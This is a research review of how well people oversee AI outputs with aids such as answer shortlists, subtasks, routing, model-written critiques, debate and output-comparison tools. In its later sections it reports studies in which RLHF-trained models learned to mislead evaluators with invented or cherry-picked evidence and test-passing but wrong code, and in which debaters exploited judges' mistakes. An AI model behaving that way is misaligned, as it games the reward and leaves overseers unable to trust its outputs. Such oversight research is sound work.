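Shortlists of possible answers have generally improved people's accuracy on simpler labelling tasks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested them on 450 people across three tasks. Fixed-length lists mostly raised accuracy. Lists that were longer when the model was less certain raised it further, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites earlier work in which people labelled images more accurately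 when they had to choose from such a list.

Those lists helped partly by ruling out answers. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message is deceptive, a list of both answers rules out nothing. The rater gets only an argument for each side, and such pairs of arguments helped raters little in the earlier experiments.

The second aid divides the question into subtasks. For example, the model can split the question of who was prime minister when a city's oldest bridge opened into finding the bridge, finding the date and naming the prime minister. If the model's confidence is low only for the bridge, a person can look that up and leave the rest to the model. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, sent those with confidence below 80% to the rater for help, and combined all the answers into a final one. In the later study, the rater could also edit the model's high-confidence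 answers and reviewed the final answer.

### How much could people add?

Without any aid, people were right on a fair number of questions that the AI got wrong:

| | Xu and colleagues (GPT-5-mini, 952 test questions) | Shi and colleagues (Sonnet, 3,957 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' vote right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Only the raters right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right | 27.9% | 15.5% |
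| Perfect router | 77.8% | 78.0% |

The raters complemented Sonnet better than a second AI model, Gemini, would have. On the test questions, always picking the better answer from Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the raters. The raters were no more accurate than Gemini, but their mistakes overlapped less with Sonnet's.

These figures probably overstate what people could add to ordinary checking, because the researchers needed tasks on which AI makes mistakes. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which it scored far higher. The earlier study left one source out of its routing analysis because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of it right. The models were also much weaker than the best available by late 2026, and those stronger models would leave fewer errors to correct.

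### A steady average that hides lost corrections

In the larger study, the aids barely changed the raters' overall accuracy. They did change which questions the raters got right:

| Aid | Overall accuracy | Change where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

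An invented batch of 100 questions shows how this can happen. The model is right on 65 and wrong on 35, roughly as Sonnet was:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right where the model is right | 50 | 56 |
| Raters right where the model is wrong | 13 | 7 |
| Raters' total | 63 | 63 |
| Perfect router's total | 78 | 72 |

A company that tracked only its raters' overall accuracy would see no change, even though the raters now catch 7 of the model's 35 errors, down from 13.

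The real figures imply a similar loss. A perfect router's score falls from 78.0% to about 72.4% with Sonnet's shortlist, and from 76.6% to about 71.4% with Gemini's subtasks.

For agent safety, the type of error matters as well as the number of errors. Unaided raters wrongly approved 10.3% of the detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, compared with 18.8% for raters with the shortlist and 15.1% for those with subtasks. The aided raters did better on safe plans, so the aids may mainly have made them more willing to approve.

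This comparison is shaky because all the unaided judgements on the robot tasks came from only 11 people. They made about 175 judgements each, compared with about 90 for each person who saw the shortlist. A few unusually careful people, or the extra practice, could explain part of the difference.

### Why did the earlier shortlist look better?

Xu and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested GPT-5-mini's shortlist on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. With the shortlist, individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

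Most of this came from the 17.4-point gain on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance. The paper calls this pattern over-reliance, but the shortlist did not make raters less accurate on the AI's errors. Its failure to help on those questions, where people were most needed, is a less serious problem.

The overall gain also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers took a majority vote on each question, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more correct answers out of 122.

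The results may differ partly because these raters had fewer correct judgements for the aid to undo. Unaided, they were right on about a fifth of the cases the AI got wrong, while the raters in the October study were right on more than a third. The May study also tested the shortlist only where the model was unsure, and an aid may do more harm when the model is confident and wrong.

### The right answer was on the list

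Shi and colleagues found that raters seldom picked the right candidate from a shortlist when the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, which is when a shortlist ought to help most. Among responses in these cases that picked a listed candidate, only 11% were right on the deception questions and 16% on the task of choosing between two replies, well below the 50% expected from picking at random between two candidates.

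The raters did not know which candidate the model preferred, but the arguments could give it away. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that made sense only if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet argued confidently that the statement was truthful, and introduced the opposite view with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw these arguments decided that the assistant was honest. (The researchers picked this example from the cases where the aid had the largest effect, so it shows how the aid can mislead and not how often.)

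The earlier team suspected that raters fixed on whichever candidate came first. That can't be the whole explanation, since the problem persisted when the order was random.

GPT-5-mini's suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check. A rater who had missed a detail in a long story could go back and look for it once the model had proposed an answer. The suggestions did more harm on tedious tasks, such as working through a deeply nested logical expression. A careful person could solve these alone, but a ready-made answer let raters skip the work.

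### When can a question be divided?

Subtasks had very uneven results in the May study. These counts follow from its percentages for the 122 low-confidence questions, using majority votes:

| Type of question | Questions | Raters alone | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
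| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The factual questions suit this aid best. Many of them require combining several facts, so each step makes a natural subtask, and the model passed nearly half of the subtasks to people. The result for long stories is weak evidence about human help, because people answered only about 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the AI's own.

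The science questions often required satisfying several constraints at once, so answering each part separately was not enough. On some, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. The unaided score of six may be inflated, because the correct option always came first on these questions and raters chose the first option more often than they did elsewhere.

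Subtasks led to no correct answers on deception, according to the paper's tables, though its introduction describes the result as a change of zero points. GPT-5-mini had divided up the subject of each conversation instead of the question about it. One conversation, in which an AI tutor had a hidden harmful aim, became ten subtasks about gardening topics such as weeds and how to keep cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have scored about half on these yes-or-no questions, so the final answers may not have addressed the question at all.

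Shi and colleagues changed the instructions so that the model first stated the overall aim and then explained how each subtask served it, which seems to have fixed the worst of the problem. With subtasks, raters' votes were right on 71.7% of the agent logs, compared with about 61% unaided. However, Gemini's own score was also 71.7%, so the raters were no more accurate than the model.

In the new version, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters mostly reviewed its answers, which is the kind of work the aid was meant to replace.

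Even when a question divides well into subtasks, errors in one can spread. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the subtasks. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they ended up with three different wrong directors.

### Why routing missed the human corrections

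GPT-5-mini's confidence poorly predicted when people could correct it. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain of four questions out of 952.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, but the router sent only nine of those to people. On the other 76, the AI's average confidence was 70%, too high for the router to send them to people. The AI tended to be least confident on questions that people also got wrong. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen using the correct answers, would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

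Deception was the hardest case. On the agent logs, the real router did no better than the AI, although a perfect router would have gained almost 22 points. Across the three deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so recalibrating that confidence would not have helped.

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 set-ups that varied the dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with models. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the results in routing's favour. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI.

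That comparison is demanding because nobody would know in advance which of the two was better on each dataset. With all test questions pooled, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided raters scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone. Routing therefore helped a little, but a perfect router would have gained 12 points.

The missed corrections were concentrated in the safety tasks (robot, deception and agent-log questions), where the two main routing approaches each missed about 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% to 4% on the other datasets. One approach relied on how often the model repeated its answer. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so the router treated the answer as certain and missed 39 correct human refusals.

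The other approach chose between a person and the AI based on the subject of the question, not on confidence. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at recognising social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting small departures from instructions in routine work. The later team wrote such patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and made the choice. Averaged over the eight datasets, this did about one point worse than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns that seemed clear in one set of questions did not carry over to others.

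Aids made routing harder. The router already used the model's answer on 60% to 70% of questions, so most of the raters' gains on questions the model got right were redundant, but their losses on the model's errors remained. With Sonnet's shortlist, individual accuracy on those errors was 7.2 points lower after routing than with unaided raters. With Gemini's subtasks, it was only 1.7 points lower, which could be due to chance.

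### How much could be an artefact?

The October comparisons are observational. The team also used Sonnet for every shortlist and Gemini for every set of subtasks, so the results can't show which kind of aid is better.

A larger worry is that the aids had no web search, whereas the Sonnet and Gemini answers that defined "model right" and "model wrong" came from models that could search on two of the datasets. A rater might therefore have seen advice that differed from the answer used in the comparison. On the factual questions, the shortlist lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, which suggests that raters accepted answers the model gave from memory when they could have found better ones themselves.

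Missing search can't account for all the lost corrections, though. Over the whole study, raters with the shortlist made about 220 fewer corrections of Sonnet's errors than unaided raters did. Unaided raters made only about 165 corrections on the two datasets with search, so losing all of those would still leave about 55 unexplained.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. A transcript was labelled deceptive only if the agent completed its hidden task. If the agent tried and failed, the transcript was labelled innocent, and a rater who correctly noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues also found one log where raters seemed to have repeated an error by Gemini or Sonnet, but the log did contain the harmful behaviour that the model had described. On their main deception dataset, the raters and both models all scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions, which could mean that the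 questions were misleading or that the labels often depended on a debatable idea of deception.

The unaided groups may have had some help. Participants in the May study could use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. If many used them, the study's comparison understates the effect of the shortlist, whether that effect was helpful or harmful.

Despite these problems, the aids probably made people's errors more like the AI's. People's accuracy fell substantially where the model was wrong, with two different aids from two different models, though the exact size of the drop is much less certain. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that quotations without a verdict did not lower accuracy where the AI was wrong, but neither of these studies tested that kind of aid on deception or agent logs.

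### Would experts do better?

Both studies recruited lay raters. Fraud investigators or software maintainers might notice more in an agent's log, but evidence about experts on other tasks is mixed.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority vote of 48 experts with two AI models trained to judge management research pitches. The experts were right on 37 of 89 pitches and the AI on 56. On 13 pitches (14.6%), the experts were right and the AI was wrong, which is close to the 12.7% that lay raters could add to Sonnet. The experts had no AI help, so the study doesn't show how an aid would have affected them.

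In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored teaching videos on a five-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. When the AI's scores were genuine, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

Part of that improvement may arise because the person who decided the correct scores had read the AI's comments. When measured against standards based only on the experts' unaided scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The study also had no group that took a second look without AI help.

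The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with deliberate errors. Raters disagreed with 44% of these errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they could partly tell the difference but missed more than half of the errors. They did not always follow the errors they missed. Raters revised only 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

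Teaching experience also did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. One biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve raters, working alone, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake.

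## Do critiques and debates written by models help human judges?

A written critique can help a rater see a mistake they would never have found alone, such as the biology error that Dong and colleagues' raters missed. But model-written critiques also describe mistakes that don't exist, and a rater who couldn't find the real mistake may be unable to tell when a critique is wrong.

### Sandwiching

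To test whether people can oversee a system that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the answers. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise systems that outperform every expert, when nobody will be able to score the answers.

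*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version with answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialist subjects. Another five answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Everyone could chat freely with Anthropic's assistant at the time, and later answered other questions without it.

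| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, a result called complementarity. They achieved this by cross-examining the model, which included asking for facts and definitions before asking the whole question, resetting the chat to ask about each option separately, and requesting quotations that they could look up in the story.

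The two groups had only five people each, and the researchers dropped one person from each because they scored 84% and 89% without the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers rarely learn. This feedback seems to have mattered little, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was wrong on about 16 of these. It made 22 mistakes in total, so a company that rechecked only the less confident answers would have missed most of them.

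### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in short summaries. Some raters also saw up to eight critiques by an OpenAI model and could adopt any of them with a click. These raters listed about 50% more faults than those without critiques and took only slightly longer.

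A rater who accepts every suggestion will also produce a longer list, so the researchers checked whether the listed faults were real. For some summaries, they had asked writers to include a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record it. Raters with critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. The writers also judged whether the other faults on each list were real. The valid share was about the same with critiques (71%) as without (73%), but because the lists were longer, valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

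The aided raters also found fewer faults themselves. They adopted about as many model critiques as unaided raters found faults, so they wrote only about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. This may be harmless if the model had already named the faults the raters would have found, but the study doesn't show whether it had.

The model's critiques also left out some flaws that the model could detect. Saunders and colleagues chose between pairs of summaries in two ways, by the model's direct score for each summary and by the severity of the faults in its critiques. The direct scores picked better summaries, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the critiques therefore misses whatever made the scores more accurate.

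*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic, CriticGPT, on programming answers from ChatGPT. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in many of these answers and written a description of each. The critic caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code by hand, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

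The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints catches more real bugs but usually contains more false ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated many critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest score:

score = r + λn

In the score r + λn, r is a second model's estimate of how highly a contractor would rate the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much to reward length. In an invented example, a critique with two comments has r = 1.0 and one with six has r = 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the short critique scores higher, at 1.2 against 1.0. If λ is 0.2, the long one scores higher, at 1.6 against 1.4. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for raters whose judgements train a model.

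They also had contractors start from the critic's list and delete, edit or add comments:

| Reviewer | Completeness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Critic alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with critic | About the same as the critic | In between |

The contractors mainly filtered the critic's comments, often deleting them but less often adding new ones. This removed some false alarms but didn't make the reviews more complete than the critic's own, so a company that cares only about missed bugs could leave the contractors out. For the same number of false alarms, however, a contractor and the critic together were more thorough than the critic alone at any setting of λ.

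The researchers then ran the critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers saw its critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating fell substantially in only 6% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique, and there was no answer key to show which of the lower ratings were deserved.

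### AI code reviewers at work

Companies have since begun to use AI agents that comment automatically on proposed changes to their software, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). This code has no deliberately planted bugs, so researchers often count how many comments programmers act on. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a study of tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 60% of valid comments by people led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

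Programmers acted more often on comments about a specific piece of code than on comments about the whole change, and more often when the comment was mostly code. They acted on 12.8% of one tool's comments when they had asked for them and 6.8% when the comments appeared automatically. The least experienced programmers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced. They may have had more to learn from the comments or been worse at recognising bad ones, just as inexperienced radiologists were worse at recognising wrong suggestions.

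Other measures give very different numbers. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. But as the paper points out, a programmer can close a discussion without fixing the problem, so this figure can't be compared with a rate of code changes. Even a code change doesn't prove the comment was right. These rates measure how often programmers go along with AI reviewers, which is closer to agreement than accuracy.

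It also matters which faults the comments cover. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which reviews of AI agents' code changes focused on style rather than deeper concerns. Most of the agents' changes got no review.

### Why a false claim should be hard to defend

A rater who can't tell whether a critique is right might benefit from a critique of the critique. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed turning this into a contest. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and reply to each other, and a human judge picks the winner. In training, each system would be rewarded for winning.

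Debate rests on the hope that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. Suppose two debaters have read a long story and the judge has not. One falsely claims that the captain turned the ship around to save fuel, and quotes a line about the fuel running low. The other quotes a later line in which the crew refuels before the ship turns. The first debater now has to explain this line away, along with any other conflicting passage the opponent finds. Because a lie has to fit the whole story, the opponent can refute it with a single contradiction that the judge can understand, and the judge has to read only a few lines.

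In the mathematical version of this argument, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers a single expert could prove to the same judge. Unlike the judge in the theorem, human judges may find a refutation too complicated to follow or the lie more plausible. The original proposal included only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits and said that debate still needed testing with real people.

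### Why did the first experiments disagree?

Several early tests used hard questions about short stories, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and pick supporting quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Jain and colleagues later found that quotations also helped raters in fact-checking, but two opposing arguments did not.

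One possible reason was that the writers had not answered each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges five minutes, but this didn't help either.

In the next experiments, the judge could not see the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them experienced student debaters, to debate and judge. Debaters could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Some sessions used GPT-4 as the debaters or the adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive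 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with models as debaters and 21 trained human judges.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Full text for five minutes | Paid writers | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | People | 84% | 74% (single adviser) |
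| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% (single adviser) |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% (single adviser), 60% (no help) |

(The first row comes from judgements in which people had only a weak incentive to abstain, and 7% to 8% of them did. The difference in that row could be due to chance.)

Whether judges can see the story probably explains most of the disagreement. Judges who can search it already have a way to check answers, and reading arguments uses up their time, while judges who can't see it must rely on what the debaters reveal. Without help, Khan and colleagues' judges did little better than chance, so they had a lot to gain. With debate, they did about as well as people who had read the story, who score about 89% on questions of this difficulty.

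The number of turns seems to matter less. A second round added nothing in Parrish and colleagues' study, and AI judges in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were equally accurate after one turn and two. Khan and colleagues let some judges ask the debaters questions between rounds, which made no difference to accuracy.

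The debaters' skill matters, at least when judges can't see the text. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4 gave far fewer quotations than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were wrong 13% of the time if the adviser was GPT-4 and 40% of the time if it was a person. Khan and colleagues got better debates from a later model by generating 16 versions of each argument and having a model choose the most persuasive. But lack of skill can't explain Parrish and colleagues' result, because their writers were experienced and earned a bonus for convincing the judge.

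The choice of comparison also affects how impressive debate looks. Parrish and colleagues compared it with quotations for both sides, and the later studies compared it mainly with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Neither of the later studies gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so some of debate's advantage may come from the evidence rather than the argument. Arnesen and colleagues came closer to testing this, with AI judges:

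| What the AI judge saw | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers on opposite sides, who did not answer each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of the gain on the easier questions and more than half of the gain on the harder ones. The rest came with debate, which is what the theory is about.

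Michael and colleagues added the single adviser partway through the project, so practice or changes in who took part could explain some of the difference (p = 0.04). They also found that in 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. They expect better debaters to avoid this problem, though better debaters would also be better at lying.

Judges' confidence was another weak point. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by:

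S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

In this formula, p is the final probability that the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. A judge who always gave 80% to one answer, and was right 80% of the time, would average about −0.72 before the penalty for length. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions, judges averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than if they had said 50% and stopped immediately, even though they picked the right answer 74% to 80% of the time. The length penalty lowered these averages by only about 0.2, so confident mistakes must have offset most of what the judges gained from being right.

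### Debates about real-world claims

Overseers often have opinions about a claim before they check it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both the mainstream and sceptical groups. The single adviser was worse for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

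In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

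The title's claim that humans correct their judgements is stronger than this comparison supports. Judges chose between two answers, and the debate group started below 50% accuracy, so changing their minds at random would also have improved their accuracy. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With so few people, the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and its nine-point lead over the adviser group could be due to chance. Results from a separate set of judges, who read debates before a group discussion, give the claim some support. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, although this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both sets of judges, 61.3% of answers were right after a debate.

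Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. Combining separate answers into votes weighted by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This suggests that a company with several raters per question should collect their answers separately.

The same experiment shows how much the position of human judges has changed since the GPT-4 debates. Before seeing any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%. Simply asking one of these models would have given far better results than the people who judged debates achieved. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's plain answer, and the experiment simulates this by making one debater defend a falsehood. The experiment doesn't show that debate is the best way to use a model that is already answering as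 accurately as it can.

Debate also had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

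### What if models learn to persuade?

Critiques and debates rely on people recognising good arguments. But a model trained on human approval may learn whatever wins approval, which could include making better arguments for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict human ratings and developers train the main model to get high predicted ratings.

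Evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer and argument about a story of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The researchers compared their judgements of outputs from before and after the training:

| Task and source of the training signal | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
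| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made people approve more outputs but barely increased the share that were correct. Evaluators did worse than chance on the stories with the first training signal. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones.

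These models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and far weaker than current ones. The evaluators were also in a hurry. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing just the two simplest tests, which cover little of what a correct program needs. A developer can avoid that failure by running harder tests, but the evaluators used simple ones in practice, writing about 2.4 per program. Hurried ratings can't fully explain the effect either, since the first training signal for the stories came from people who had judged without a time limit. Many paid raters also have little time per task. The effect may be much larger or smaller in today's systems, but the incentive is the same.

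McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so a convincing report of an imaginary bug could earn a reward. They partly guarded against this by giving raters a description of the bug planted in the code, which made it easy to see when a critique had missed it. The description was less help in judging any other bugs a critique listed, which may be one reason invented bugs remained common.

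Khan and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about debate. When they selected arguments for persuasiveness, a single adviser became more misleading and AI judges became less accurate. With two debaters, the same selection made the judges more accurate, because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. The researchers point out that the improvement depended on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent an alternative story, and a judge who had never seen the original couldn't tell. They were also selecting among finished arguments, which exploits the judge's weaknesses much less than training does.

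Researchers have since trained models through debate, with AI judges instead of people. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

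## Do tools for viewing many outputs at once help evaluators find patterns?

A developer who is about to replace one model with another needs to know how the new model behaves across thousands of answers, because some faults appear only at that scale. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short stories about a doctor's day. The doctor was a woman in 73% of the stories when the prompt gave no name, but a man in 99% when the prompt named the doctor Smith. Each story is acceptable on its own, so a rater marking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

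Tools for viewing many outputs at once can group similar outputs, count words or behaviours that are more common in one model's outputs than in another's, chart side-by-side scores with the reasons for them, or search long records of what an agent did. Counting words across many texts can reveal habits that colouring the words of a single text can't, such as a model's overuse of "testament".

### How software finds differences between two sets of texts

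Hedderich and colleagues' tool, Spotlight, takes two sets of outputs, from two prompts or two models, and looks for token patterns. A token pattern is a set of tokens, and it occurs in a text if the text contains all of them, in any order:

p occurs in g if p ⊆ set(g)

The pattern {Dear, Professor} occurs in every email that contains both words. Spotlight reports patterns that occur more often in one set of texts than in the other, and a person then reads the texts to work out what the patterns mean.

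The main difficulty in comparing two sets of outputs is ignoring differences that arise by chance, since a model gives varied answers even to the same prompt. A thousand different words form 499,500 pairs. Testing every pair for a difference between the sets at the usual threshold of 0.05 could flag about 25,000 pairs even if both sets came from the same model and prompt.

The researchers compared several methods and chose one called Premise, which treats finding patterns as data compression. It keeps a pattern only if writing the pattern down shortens the total description of which tokens appear in which set. A chance difference in a few texts usually takes more space to write down than it saves.

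To test the methods, the researchers planted known differences between sets of texts. In one test, half of the doctors in the first set of stories were men, and the share in the second set varied. With 100 stories per set, Premise detected the difference when the second share was 70% but not when it was 60%. With ten stories per set, it did not detect the difference even at 80%. A simpler method based on word counts did detect the difference at 80% with ten stories per set. But when that method compared formal and informal emails, the first patterns it listed were "to", "you", "and" and "your". On the same emails, about 90% of Premise's patterns overlapped with a planted difference, and it found about 70% of the planted differences at least in part.

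### Did the patterns help people?

Hedderich and colleagues recruited 50 people online, most of whom had never programmed, and excluded three who failed quality checks. Each participant compared two groups of ten short texts and described any general differences, after being told there might be none, one or several. Everyone did this for two topics, once with a token pattern and once without, in random order. The person who marked the answers didn't know which ones had been written with a pattern on display.

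One topic was a description of Dr Smith or Dr Li, and the difference to find was the doctor's gender. The other was a farmer's harvest, for which the researchers took all the texts from a single prompt and swapped the crops in one group, so the crops were the only real difference. The pattern appeared in a box showing that "maize" and "beans" occurred more often in group 1.

Without a pattern, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the gender difference and 25% noticed the crops. With patterns, significantly more participants noticed each, and the increase was larger for the crops. Participants were also faster on average with patterns, taking 207 seconds instead of 301 on the harvest texts.

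Patterns were much less effective at stopping people from reporting differences that weren't there. On the harvest texts, 54% of participants without a pattern reported a false difference, such as more machinery or larger farms, compared with 43% of those with one. These percentages fit 13 of 24 people and 10 of 23, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

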